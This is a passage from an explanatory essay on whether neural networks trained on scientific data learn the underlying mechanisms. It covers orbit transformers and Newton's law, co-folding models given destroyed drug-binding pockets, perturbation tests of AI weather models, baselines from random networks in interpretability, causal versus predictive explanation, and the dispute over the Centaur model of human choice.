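Liu and colleagues first examined how the trained transformer that Vafa's team had released represents the 7,000 coordinate bins. Each bin begins training as its own random list of numbers, so nothing in the initial lists indicates that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When they tried to read the coordinates back from the trained lists with a linear probe, the $R^2$ was only about 0.86, and points from a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. With positions this imprecise, the network can't compute distances precisely, let alone $1/r^2$.

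Continuous coordinates avoid this problem, but small errors build up as the network feeds its predictions back in, and the predicted planet often falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set they tried.

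This still didn't produce Newton's law. When the network could see 100 past positions, linear probes could read off the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. Liu and colleagues then cut the context, the number of past positions the network sees, down to two. Their reason comes from Newtonian mechanics. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, a planet's next position is approximately

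$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r(t)}{\lVert\vec r(t)\rVert^3},$$

where $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. So two positions are enough for anyone who can calculate the pull. They aren't enough to draw the ellipse, which takes at least three points even when the position of the sun is known. With two positions, the network encoded the force:

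| Past positions the network sees | Probe $R^2$ for force | Probe $R^2$ for the ellipse | Predictions far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

According to Liu and colleagues, the ellipse model predicted better because fitting a curve to many points is more robust to noise than calculating a force from two. A scientist who chose between these networks by accuracy alone would therefore choose the one further from Newtonian mechanics. That would be the right choice for predicting planets on undisturbed orbits, but not for asking what happens when a second star passes by, because the planet then leaves its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism can deal with situations so unlike its training data.

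Their results explain the earlier failure but don't quite reverse it, because Vafa's team tested what the network learns easily from a few examples, while Liu's team tested what information a probe can read from the network's internal activity, whether or not the network uses it. Liu's team also used simpler data. $GM$ was 1 in every simulated orbit, so the pull on the planet depended only on its position, and the network never had to learn how force varies with the sun's mass. A score of 0.9 is also hard to interpret, because the network receives the planet's position as input, and a probe on an untrained network might do fairly well.

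The larger limitation is that the researchers had to know Newton's laws already to run this test. They chose two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs only two, and they probed for force because they knew force was the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. A physicist studying an unfamiliar system would have two networks that had learned different things and would not know what to probe for in either.

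Building known physics into a network can help scientists recover an unknown law from it. Vafa and colleagues describe work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, whose architecture imposed Newton's laws of motion. Those laws say how a body responds to a force but not how gravity depends on mass and distance, so the law of gravity still had to be discovered. This approach seems more realistic for research than hoping that a general-purpose network will find everything, because scientists usually know some of the relevant laws and want to find the rest.

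### Altering a drug's binding site

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, where opposite charges and other attractions hold them. *Co-folding* models like AlphaFold 3 predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule, such as a drug, bound to it. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four of these models. Destroying the pocket should dislodge the molecule if the models have learned the physics of binding, but should make little difference if they recognise the protein from the rest of its sequence and put the molecule where it usually goes.

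Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of CDK2's amino acids touch the ATP, and Masters and colleagues changed all eleven in three ways. One version replaced them with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so leaves the binding pocket nearly bare. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one very different in size and polarity.

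With glycine, all four models left the ATP where it was. With phenylalanine, some models shifted it, but two kept it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The dissimilar amino acids also failed to dislodge it. Memorizing this complex can't fully explain the results, because three of the models behaved the same way on MEK1, a protein complex that was not in their training data. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. For more than half of those it had originally predicted correctly, it kept the molecule in the same position after each kind of change.

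To check their expectations, they also ran simulations based on physical forces, which estimate how often the molecule stays bound:

| CDK2 pocket | Share of time bound in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% |
| Glycine | 42% |
| Phenylalanine | 0% |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% |

These figures make the glycine test much weaker evidence than it appears. If ATP still binds 42% of the time, a model that leaves it in place isn't clearly wrong, and the result roughly fits both accounts. The other two changes do distinguish between the accounts, and the models did badly on them.

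The simulations also change how another test should be interpreted. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to a sugar molecule, which weakens its binding to its protein. One model, Chai-1, moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. But in their simulation, the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and only 6% of the time with two. The models that hardly reacted to the first group were therefore closer to the simulation. A scientist's intuition about what a mechanism implies can be wrong, so it's worth calculating the implication before using it to judge a model.

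Masters and colleagues suggest that the models hold on to the original position because they take alignments of related proteins as input. Changing a few amino acids doesn't change which known proteins are most closely related, so the search very likely returns the same alignment, and the network receives much the same information. If so, the experiment shows how the whole system behaves but is weaker evidence of what the network has learned about atoms, since the alignment may outweigh that knowledge. Running the models without alignments would help to settle this. Alignments are probably not the full explanation, though, because *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that predicted structures also change too little in ESMFold, which works from a single sequence.

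The models' confidence scores give little warning of such errors, which is a more immediate worry for drug designers. Among complexes where AlphaFold 3 was highly confident, it placed the molecule in its original position 78% of the time with the pocket intact, and still did so in 42% to 52% of cases after the pocket was destroyed. These results show that accuracy on natural proteins is poor support for claims about the effects of altering them, although the changes were too drastic to show how the models handle a single mutation.

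### Disturbing the weather

A weather model has passed similar tests. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) experimented on Pangu-Weather, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They initially hypothesized that a local disturbance would affect the model's forecast everywhere at once, because nothing in its training prevents this. In the real atmosphere, a local disturbance takes time to affect distant places.

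To see the effect of a disturbance clearly, they needed an atmosphere in which nothing else was happening. They took the average state for a season, $\bar x$, and measured how much the network $N$ changes it in one step. Then they subtracted that change at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \bigl[N(\bar x) - \bar x\bigr] + f.$$

Here $f$ is a steady push, such as extra heating. If the atmosphere starts at $\bar x$ and there is no push, it stays there, so any change comes from the disturbance.

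In the hardest of their four tests, they created a region of low pressure several kilometres up, without the winds that normally go with it. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind had doubled in speed and turned clockwise, and after six it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure, as winds outside the tropics normally do. The Earth's rotation should turn the wind at roughly this rate. When they repeated the test on the equator, where the rotation has less effect, the wind turned more slowly.

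The other tests went well too. Steady heating in the tropics produced the pattern of waves that theory predicts. A disturbance over the North Pacific grew into realistic storms and spread downstream. Weak areas of low pressure in the Atlantic faded, while those that started more than about 5 hectopascals below normal grew into hurricanes. Removing all the moisture from the air made one of these growing storms decay.

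Hakim and Masanam conclude that the network has encoded realistic physics. Their results clearly rule out the hypothesis they started with, but that wasn't a strong rival. A stronger one is that the network pulls whatever it receives towards weather resembling its training data. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) found that another model, Aurora, produced realistic forecasts even when it started from a picture of a cat. Such a tendency could bring the wind into line with the pressure without any physics of motion. It explains less well why, before that, the wind first blew inwards and then turned at about the right rate, and Pangu-Weather itself settled into unrealistic fields when it started from noise. So the test is still some evidence for their conclusion. But the agreement is qualitative, since Hakim and Masanam didn't run the same experiments in a physics-based model,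 and realistic behaviour may not extend to every model or situation. In the cyclone retraining study, FourCastNet's winds fell out of balance with the pressure near the centres of storms.

More recent work compares several models and uses a clearer baseline. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) let four AI weather models run freely for 30 days, by which time their forecasts no longer matched the actual weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced the temperatures with the true ones every six hours, but not the winds. Temperature and wind constrain each other physically, so the winds should move closer to the truth than in a run with no replacements. On their overall measure of improvement in the variables they had not replaced, Prithvi WxC scored highest, at 52.2%, and GraphCast lowest, at 20.5%. GraphCast became unstable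 when they replaced temperatures at every height, but not when they left out the highest levels.

It would be useful to test a simple statistical model that had only learned which winds tend to accompany which temperatures. If it also improved the winds, an improvement would not by itself be evidence of learned dynamics. The spread between the four models is informative either way, because all of them forecast well and a scientist couldn't have told from their forecasts that they would respond so differently. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) found similar disagreement among AI climate models in tests with the sea surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer, far outside their training data. Some models warmed the land more than the sea, as physics-based models do, and others didn't.

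As with the orbits, the model that behaves more like the physics can be the worse predictor. Real weather shows what scientists call the butterfly effect. Tiny errors grow extremely fast at small scales and spread to larger ones, so making the initial error smaller gains less and less extra forecasting time. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models normally lack this effect. They could even train networks to run the weather backwards, with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days into the past, although friction and other irreversible processes should make that practically impossible. (*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) also found that four recent models that forecast probabilities struggle to capture the rapid early growth of small errors.)

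Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which forecast in steps of 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours. In the 24-hour version, errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, errors grew much more like they do in physics-based models, and forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the versions with longer steps do better because they learn the average effect of small, fast processes without inheriting the errors those processes amplify. Part of the difference could arise because a nine-day forecast takes 216 one-hour steps but only nine one-day steps. But the researchers found the same trend in a simplified system with known equations, where they could also vary which processes the training data included.

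### Explanations of untrained networks

All these tests compare a model with a rival that somebody has thought of. A more basic danger is that a method of analysis would produce a finding whatever the network had learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the data in a way that was common at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the neuroscientists had tested so many small regions, without correcting for their number, that some were bound to match by chance.

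*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It collects cases where feature attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing.

The simplest remedy is to run the same analysis on untrained copies of the network. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score of the explanation for the trained network, for example a probe's accuracy, and let $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(B)}$ be the scores for $B$ copies with random parameters. Then

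$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

estimates how often a network that had learned nothing would score so well. If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, $\hat p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, provided none of them matches it. The paper says that no dead salmon can survive this test, which is slightly too strong, because at that threshold up to about one random network in twenty would still pass.

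In the paper's examples, probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, whichever layer they read. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This is because even random layers pass on a scrambled version of the words they receive, and a probe can unscramble some of it. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

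In a third example, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how the language model Pythia-160m represents their names. Using only the word representations that go into the first layer, they already reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after those representations passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography in those layers, but most of the probe's score could be obtained from the first layer's input. Without the same kind of comparison for the ellipse model, we can't tell how much of the 0.9 for force comes from training.

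Beating a random network is an easy test to pass, and the paper recommends choosing a comparison to suit the claim. For example, *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) changed the activity of features in GraphCast that are associated with strengthening storms, and reran the forecast. It also did this with other features of the same network that are active about as often but are not associated with the storm. If changing those features altered the forecast just as much, the label "strengthening storm" would not explain the effect.

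Even a genuine effect can have several explanations. The dead salmon paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the effect of a drug in a trial. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. For an explanation $e$, the error to minimise is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[D\bigl(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\bigr)\bigr],$$

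where $q$ is a question drawn from the stated set and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. They would then report how uncertain the estimate is, and whether other explanations have an equally low error.

The paper's worked example closely resembles the $\max(a,b)$ network from the discussion of ablation. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both copies of an input $x$, which is 0 or 1. One explanation is that the network works through $a$, another that it works through $b$, and a third that it uses both. All three pass a test that sets everything outside the explanation to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since $a$ alone and $b$ alone are equally simple. But if researchers also set $a$ to 1 while $x$ is 0, the network outputs 1, and the explanation that mentions only $b$ wrongly predicts 0. Doing the same with $b$ rules out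 the explanation that mentions only $a$. The interventions that separate the explanations are obvious in a network this small, but finding them in a large one is an unsolved problem. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain rather than picking one.

The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. If a probe suggests that a protein model represents an unknown chemical property, a laboratory can look for that property in real proteins without first proving that the probe would have failed on a random network. A laboratory that can afford only a few experiments might still want to test the probe on the 20 random copies first, because that costs much less.

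## Why do critics ask for mechanistic or causal explanations?

Testing real proteins for a suggested property provides evidence that studying the model cannot. Critics of the sufficiency claim think every mechanistic claim needs this kind of evidence, but they disagree about what else is missing. Some want to know causes, while others want a theory short enough for a person to reason with.

### Two faithful explanations of one light

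Scientists who explain a model in order to learn about the world rely on two approximations. Training produces a model $h^*$ that approximates the phenomenon $f$, and an explanation method then produces an explanation $g^*$ that approximates the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write this as a chain, with each arrow pointing from an approximation to its target:

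$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

Reliability concerns the left-hand link, and faithfulness concerns the right-hand link. Neither depends on how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin conclude that even perfect scores on both would not establish whether the phenomenon works the way the model does.

Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. The nine-parameter network from the beginning always gets this right by counting the switches that are up and subtracting two if both are. Another network could also always get it right by computing $\max(x_1-x_2,0)+\max(x_2-x_1,0)$, the difference between the two switch positions. A faithful explanation would mention counting only for the first network. In the real light, two wires run between the switches, and current flows only when both switches connect to the same wire, so there is no arithmetic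 involved.

A scientist might have a third network whose parts do match the wiring. Oh and Jin point out that she would get the same two scores as a colleague with the counting network. So the scores can't be her reason for believing that the light works the way her network does, even though she is right.

Their medical example is less clear-cut. Researchers trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays, and saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that indicate left and right. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

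Ordinary testing caught that mistake, but Oh and Jin describe a version that it couldn't catch. Suppose that in every hospital anyone can test, sick patients lie on the table differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs would then make identical predictions, so validating them at more hospitals wouldn't tell them apart. Researchers would need an image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one. They might edit an existing image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, but they would first have to suspect that the model was using posture.

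A defender of the sufficiency claim can fairly say that this is hypothesis testing, one of the three methods. Oh and Jin would probably agree, since they count interventions on the phenomenon among the outside evidence that could close the gap. Their argument rules out getting the mechanism from the model and its explanation alone.

Oh and Jin distinguish two ways of reading the chain. On the strong reading, which they reject, a faithful explanation of a reliable model shows how the phenomenon actually works. On the weak reading, it supplies a candidate hypothesis. They accept this if the explanation fits prior theory, agrees with evidence from better-known systems, or can at least be tested. The last condition is easy to meet, because scientists can test most claims about features they know how to measure. In practice, the weak reading permits nearly everything Duede wanted for discovery.

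*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) sounds much more optimistic. It argues that approximate explanations can give justified scientific insight if scientists state the explanations' limits and check them empirically. It compares models with human experts, who often judge well but explain their judgements with stories they construct afterwards. People trust the experts anyway, so perhaps they should treat post-hoc explanations of models the same way.

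The comparison seems to support a different conclusion. People trust an experienced doctor's diagnosis because of the doctor's record. If studies show that experts attend to different things from the ones they report, that is a reason to rely on the diagnosis but be wary of the doctor's explanation of it. Oh argues more convincingly that explanations suggest hypotheses, which experiments test, and that the results guide the next round of explanation. Oh and Jin could accept this, but they credit any mechanistic conclusion to the experiments.

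Oh and Jin may still be slightly wrong to include counterfactual relations in the structure that the two scores can't establish. Both hallway networks correctly imply that flipping either switch would change the light. If people have tested a model on cases they created by intervening, its accuracy supports claims about which inputs affect the outcome, but it doesn't show what connects those inputs to the outcome, such as the wires.

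### A large weight for something that has no effect

Most scientific data don't come from interventions, and a model can then predict perfectly while its weights give a false picture of the causes. Suppose a microphone on a stage picks up a singer, $z$, together with traffic noise, $d$. A second microphone beside the road picks up only the traffic. The two recordings are

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

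and the traffic is independent of the singing. A model that has to recover the singing from the recordings should compute $x_1 - x_2$, which is exactly $z$. So the roadside recording gets a weight of −1, although it's unrelated to the singing. Statisticians call $x_2$ a *suppressor*, because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

Nobody would conclude from the negative weight in the microphone example that traffic makes the singer quieter. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were two proteins in a blood sample and $z$ was the severity of a disease, a researcher could easily mistake an equally large negative weight for a protective effect.

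Ablation and retraining don't remove the problem. If $z$ and $d$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is the average squared error, the usual measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Stage recording, $x_1$ | Roadside recording, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the singing | 0.71 | 0 |
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in error when the average replaces it in the trained model | 2 | 1 |
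| Rise in error after retraining without it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect on the singing of altering the recording | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows are correct about prediction. Without the roadside recording, the best retrained linear model is $0.5x_1$, which has an error of 0.5. But the last row can't be inferred from the first four. Even the stage recording, which is correlated with the singing, has no effect on it, because the singing affects the recording and editing the tape can't change how loudly somebody sang.

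The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation explains what has gone wrong. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, uses it to work out what people want when they ask why a model made a prediction. Roughly, an account explains why $Y = y$ by citing $X = x$ if and only if:

1. its generalisations are at least approximately accurate, and $X$ and $Y$ really do have those values;
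2. it implies that $Y$ would be $y$ if someone intervened to set $X$ to $x$;
3. there is some other value, $x'$, for which $Y$ would be different if someone set $X$ to it, and the account correctly describes what $Y$ would then be.

If $Y$ is the model's output, the roadside recording passes. Turn it up by 1 and the output falls by 1, just as the weight implies. If $Y$ is the singing, it fails the third condition, because no change to the recording makes any difference to the singer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation makes the contrast explicit by writing "do" for an intervention:

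$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x_1, x_2] = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[z \mid \mathrm{do}(x_1),\ \mathrm{do}(x_2)] = \mathbb{E}[z].$$

Training approximates the expression on the left, which is the expected singing given two recordings that someone happened to find. The expression on the right is the expected singing after someone has set both recordings by hand.

Watson gives the example of Jack, a patient with no symptoms whom an accurate model diagnoses with a rare disease. Lowering only the heart rate in Jack's record reverses the diagnosis, so his heart rate explains the model's output. But it may not explain why Jack is ill, because heart rate could be a stand-in for some unmeasured process that causes the disease. The altered record might also describe a body that couldn't exist.

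Watson notes that causal questions about a model are unusually easy to answer, because researchers can give it the same patient's data twice with a single value changed, which no clinical trial can do. The sufficiency claim starts from this access to trained models, but a claim about Jack requires evidence about Jack himself, not the model.

In medicine, mistaking a predictive pattern for a causal one can be dangerous. One neural network was excellent at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Watson explains that doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. The prediction was right for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would have taken that care away from them.

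### Questions that a predictive model can answer

In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) agree that ordinary predictive models don't reveal causes, and ask what scientists can properly learn from them instead. In their view, a network's individual parameters don't help, because they don't correspond one by one to things in the world. But the network as a whole approximates a definite function. If training minimises squared error, that function is $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome among cases with inputs $x$. Scientists can therefore ask any question whose answer follows from that function and the distribution of the inputs.

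Their example is a researcher who wants to know how pupils' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics. The network predicts the mathematics grade $Y$ from all the recorded attributes of a pupil, $X$. To isolate the Portuguese grade, $X_p$, the researcher averages the network's predictions over pupils who have that grade:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[m(X) \mid X_p\bigr].$$

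Averaging over realistic cases matters a great deal. For the singer, averaging $x_1 - x_2$ over all stage recordings, whatever the traffic was doing, gives $-x_2$, and the misleading weight comes back. Averaging only over stage recordings that occur with a given level of traffic gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1 - x_2 \mid x_2] = \mathbb{E}[z \mid x_2] = 0.$$

This correctly shows that the roadside recording alone carries no information about the singing. The predictions would still be worse by 0.5 without that recording, but that answers a different question. A scientist who has written down the question beforehand won't confuse the two answers.

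Freiesleben and colleagues also estimate how wrong an answer could be. Errors arise because the trained network isn't the ideal one and because the researcher averages over a limited number of pupils. They resample the data, retrain the network and repeat the analysis to get a range for each answer. The range was narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 (out of 20) and wide outside that, where there were few pupils. Most of the uncertainty came from the network. Estimating the error partly answers another of Watson's complaints, that most explanation methods come with no error rates and so nobody can test them severely.

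The ranges depend on the assumption, which nobody can check, that the learning method is right on average across possible training sets. If every retrained network made the same mistake, the range would be narrow and wrong. The example is also a little artificial, since the researcher could have averaged the real mathematics grades for each Portuguese grade without a network. Freiesleben and colleagues say the approach is most useful when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are difficult to measure or lie in the future, so that the network can estimate the missing outcomes.

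None of this shows whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a pupil's mathematics. Watson recommends importance measures that account for correlations between inputs when the aim is to learn about the world rather than the model. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that, without further assumptions, such measures still reveal only associations. The singer example shows that they are right, because the average singing for a given stage recording is $0.5x_1$, a real association, but changing the recording does not change the singing.

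Freiesleben and colleagues describe conditions under which a predictive model can reveal a causal effect. If the other inputs account for every non-causal connection between a feature and the outcome, and none of them is a consequence of the feature, averaging over those inputs gives the effect of changing the feature. This fails for the roadside microphone because the other input, the stage recording, is a consequence of the singing, and taking it into account creates a connection that wasn't there. Models trained partly on data from interventions can also help. But a researcher can't tell from the model whether the conditions hold. That takes knowledge of pupils and schools, so the reply defends a good deal of scientific work, but the three methods still can't support mechanistic claims.

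### Theories short enough to reason with

Even a complete causal account would disappoint some critics if it ran to millions of steps. Zador (2026) argues in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, that scientists also want something they can hold in mind. For Zador, a theory is a short description that covers a much larger body of observations. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, for example, described the electrical spike in a nerve cell with four variables. Sodium flows in quickly, potassium flows out more slowly, and together these flows produce the spike. A student can work through that sequence in their head, but there is no equivalent account of AlphaFold.

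Zador thinks this kind of compression has practical value because short theories also apply to new subjects. Newton's law of gravity barely improved predictions of the planets at first, but it also applied to falling apples and the tides.

Zador acknowledges that if opaque models lead to better drugs, most people may not miss the understanding. The two main American agencies for medical and scientific research have combined budgets of over $50 billion a year, about 250 times what the national arts agency receives, and the public isn't paying for scientists' enjoyment of a good theory. So he needs evidence that prediction without understanding fails even when judged by practical results, and he relies mainly on the orbit transformer that predicted positions but not forces. That evidence is less decisive than the essay suggests, since another team later got a transformer to encode the force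 by giving it only two past positions.

His historical example also confuses whether a theory is compressed with whether its mechanism is correct. Astronomers following Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets for a thousand years by adding circles to circles. People could draw those circles and reason about them, so the system was compressed to some extent. Its main fault was that the planets don't move that way. A correct mechanism might also be too long for anyone to remember.

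Physicists have begun to worry about answers that nobody can follow. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that an AI model found a better design for a gravitational-wave detector, which works for reasons nobody understands. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce such solutions throughout physics and calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). Krenn finds this unacceptable because, to him, the point of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But in Malone's *AI's black box problem*, the theoretical physicist David Sutherland says that being able to reproduce a model's results matters more than being able to interpret it. Both could be right, since Sutherland is discussing when to accept a result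 and Krenn is discussing what physics is for.

Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Some early evidence suggests that people can learn from a network without a verbal theory. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters study ideas from the chess program AlphaZero by solving puzzles. Newsroom America reports that they got better at the puzzles and that their comments suggested some explicit grasp of the ideas, though it's hard to tell how complete that grasp was. Chess experts start with an unusually rich vocabulary for their subject, which researchers in a new field may lack.

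### Is the easiest model to understand the truest?

Part of the appeal of a compact theory is the thought that it's compact because it has found what is really going on. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, gives a reason to doubt this. The older, simpler method that Chirimuuta compares with neural networks is the population vector algorithm, which neuroscientists used for nearly three decades to estimate intended arm movements from the motor cortex. It assumes that every neuron has a preferred direction of movement, $\vec d_i$, and that its firing rate $r_i$ varies with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the actual movement. The estimate is then a weighted sum of the preferred directions, where $b_i$ is the neuron's baseline rate:

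$$\vec v = \sum_i (r_i - b_i)\,\vec d_i.$$

The population vector method also assumes that preferred directions are spread evenly. Neuroscientists now think both assumptions are false, but the method is very easy to reason with. If too many of the recorded neurons prefer up or down, estimates of diagonal movements will come out too steep, and anyone who understands the sum can see this without calculating it. Chirimuuta adopts the philosopher Henk de Regt's test of intelligibility, which is whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The population vector passes this test, and the more accurate neural networks that came later do much worse on it.

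Chirimuuta concedes most of Zador's point by holding that prediction and understanding trade off. But the argument also weakens the case for treating intelligibility as a sign of truth, because in this case the intelligible model was the one with the false assumptions. And if intelligibility depends partly on scientists' skills and background knowledge, as de Regt holds, a model that baffles one generation might be manageable for the next.

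In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart draws on several existing theories of understanding to set out five conditions for a network to let someone understand why something happens. There must be an explanation, it must be correct in central respects, and the person must accept it, have good reason to accept it, and be able to draw inferences from it. These include inferences about what would have happened if things had been slightly different.

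Suppose a network correctly forecasts a thunderstorm. One group of researchers built an ensemble of 32 such networks using almost no meteorological knowledge, and its forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physics-based model. To understand the storm through the network, a forecaster would need the network to contain an explanation of the storm, and would need to accept that explanation and reason from it. The network may contain one, but scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they can do neither. Beisbart thinks these conditions are rarely met when people simply train a network and read its outputs.

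Beisbart does not extend the objection to networks whose architecture is adapted to a specific problem, and AlphaFold 2, with its triangular updates, is plausibly one of them. Beisbart also accepts that scientists can use an opaque network to infer facts that help explain a phenomenon, as part of a longer investigation. On this view, Sullivan and other optimists have mostly been discussing laboratories that spend years working with a network, while the sceptics have mostly been discussing forecasters with a single output.

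None of these authors shows that every phenomenon has a short theory. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that everyday knowledge depends on many details that can't be compressed. If the same is true of protein folding, critics who fault AlphaFold for lacking a compact theory may be objecting to a property of proteins rather than a flaw in the model.

### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people could avoid much of this trouble by building readable models instead of opaque ones wherever readable ones are good enough. She argued in 2019 that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and people could use the explanation instead. She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data are tables with meaningful columns. Three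 "if" rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as well as the commercial tool COMPAS did. The Rashomon effect supports this argument because a large set of equally good models is more likely to include one that people can read.

Rudin was mainly concerned with high-stakes decisions such as bail, but the proposal is attractive for science too. A doctor looking at a readable pneumonia model would see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and could ask why before anyone used the model.

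Using readable models doesn't address the other objections, though. The formula $x_1 - x_2$ is about as readable as a model can be, but it can still lead readers to a false conclusion about causes. Anybody can follow the hallway network's nine parameters, but nobody can learn anything about the wires from them. Under Rudin's proposal, a scientist knows what the model computes and can go straight to asking whether the world works that way.

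The usual reply is that sometimes no readable model performs as well. Freiesleben and colleagues say this is true of a growing number of scientific problems, and that a readable model that fits the world badly is no solution. Their school example doesn't really support them. The network had an average squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a linear formula, but it used every attribute in the data, while the formula used only the Portuguese grade. A linear formula with the same inputs as the network might have closed much of the gap.

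Thackshanaramana's comparison was fairer, and in it logistic regression was only slightly less accurate than combinations of decision trees. Whether three or four points of accuracy justify using a less readable model depends on the use. Someone looking for candidate hypotheses could reasonably accept the lower accuracy to keep the model readable.

Proteins are the clearest case for the reply. Biologists still have no readable rules for getting from a sequence to a structure, so anyone who refused to use opaque models would have to do without most of AlphaFold's predictions. Weather is an intermediate case. Meteorologists wrote the equations in the physics-based models and can explain them, but Beisbart notes that newer networks are now more accurate. A meteorologist can use the network to forecast a storm and the equations to study why it formed, but only because people had already worked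 out the equations.

### The dispute over Centaur

Psychologists have readable models of many kinds of human choice, so they can compare an opaque model directly with these. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on written records of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than established cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when the cover story was changed and in some new kinds of task.

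Binz and colleagues see this breadth as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. A cognitive model usually covers one sort of task, while Centaur covers gambling, memory, learning and much else. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues don't think its predictions amount to a theory at all. When they gave Centaur a standard memory task, it could repeat lists of hundreds of digits, though most people manage about seven. Centaur can therefore predict people's choices without having the limits of human memory.

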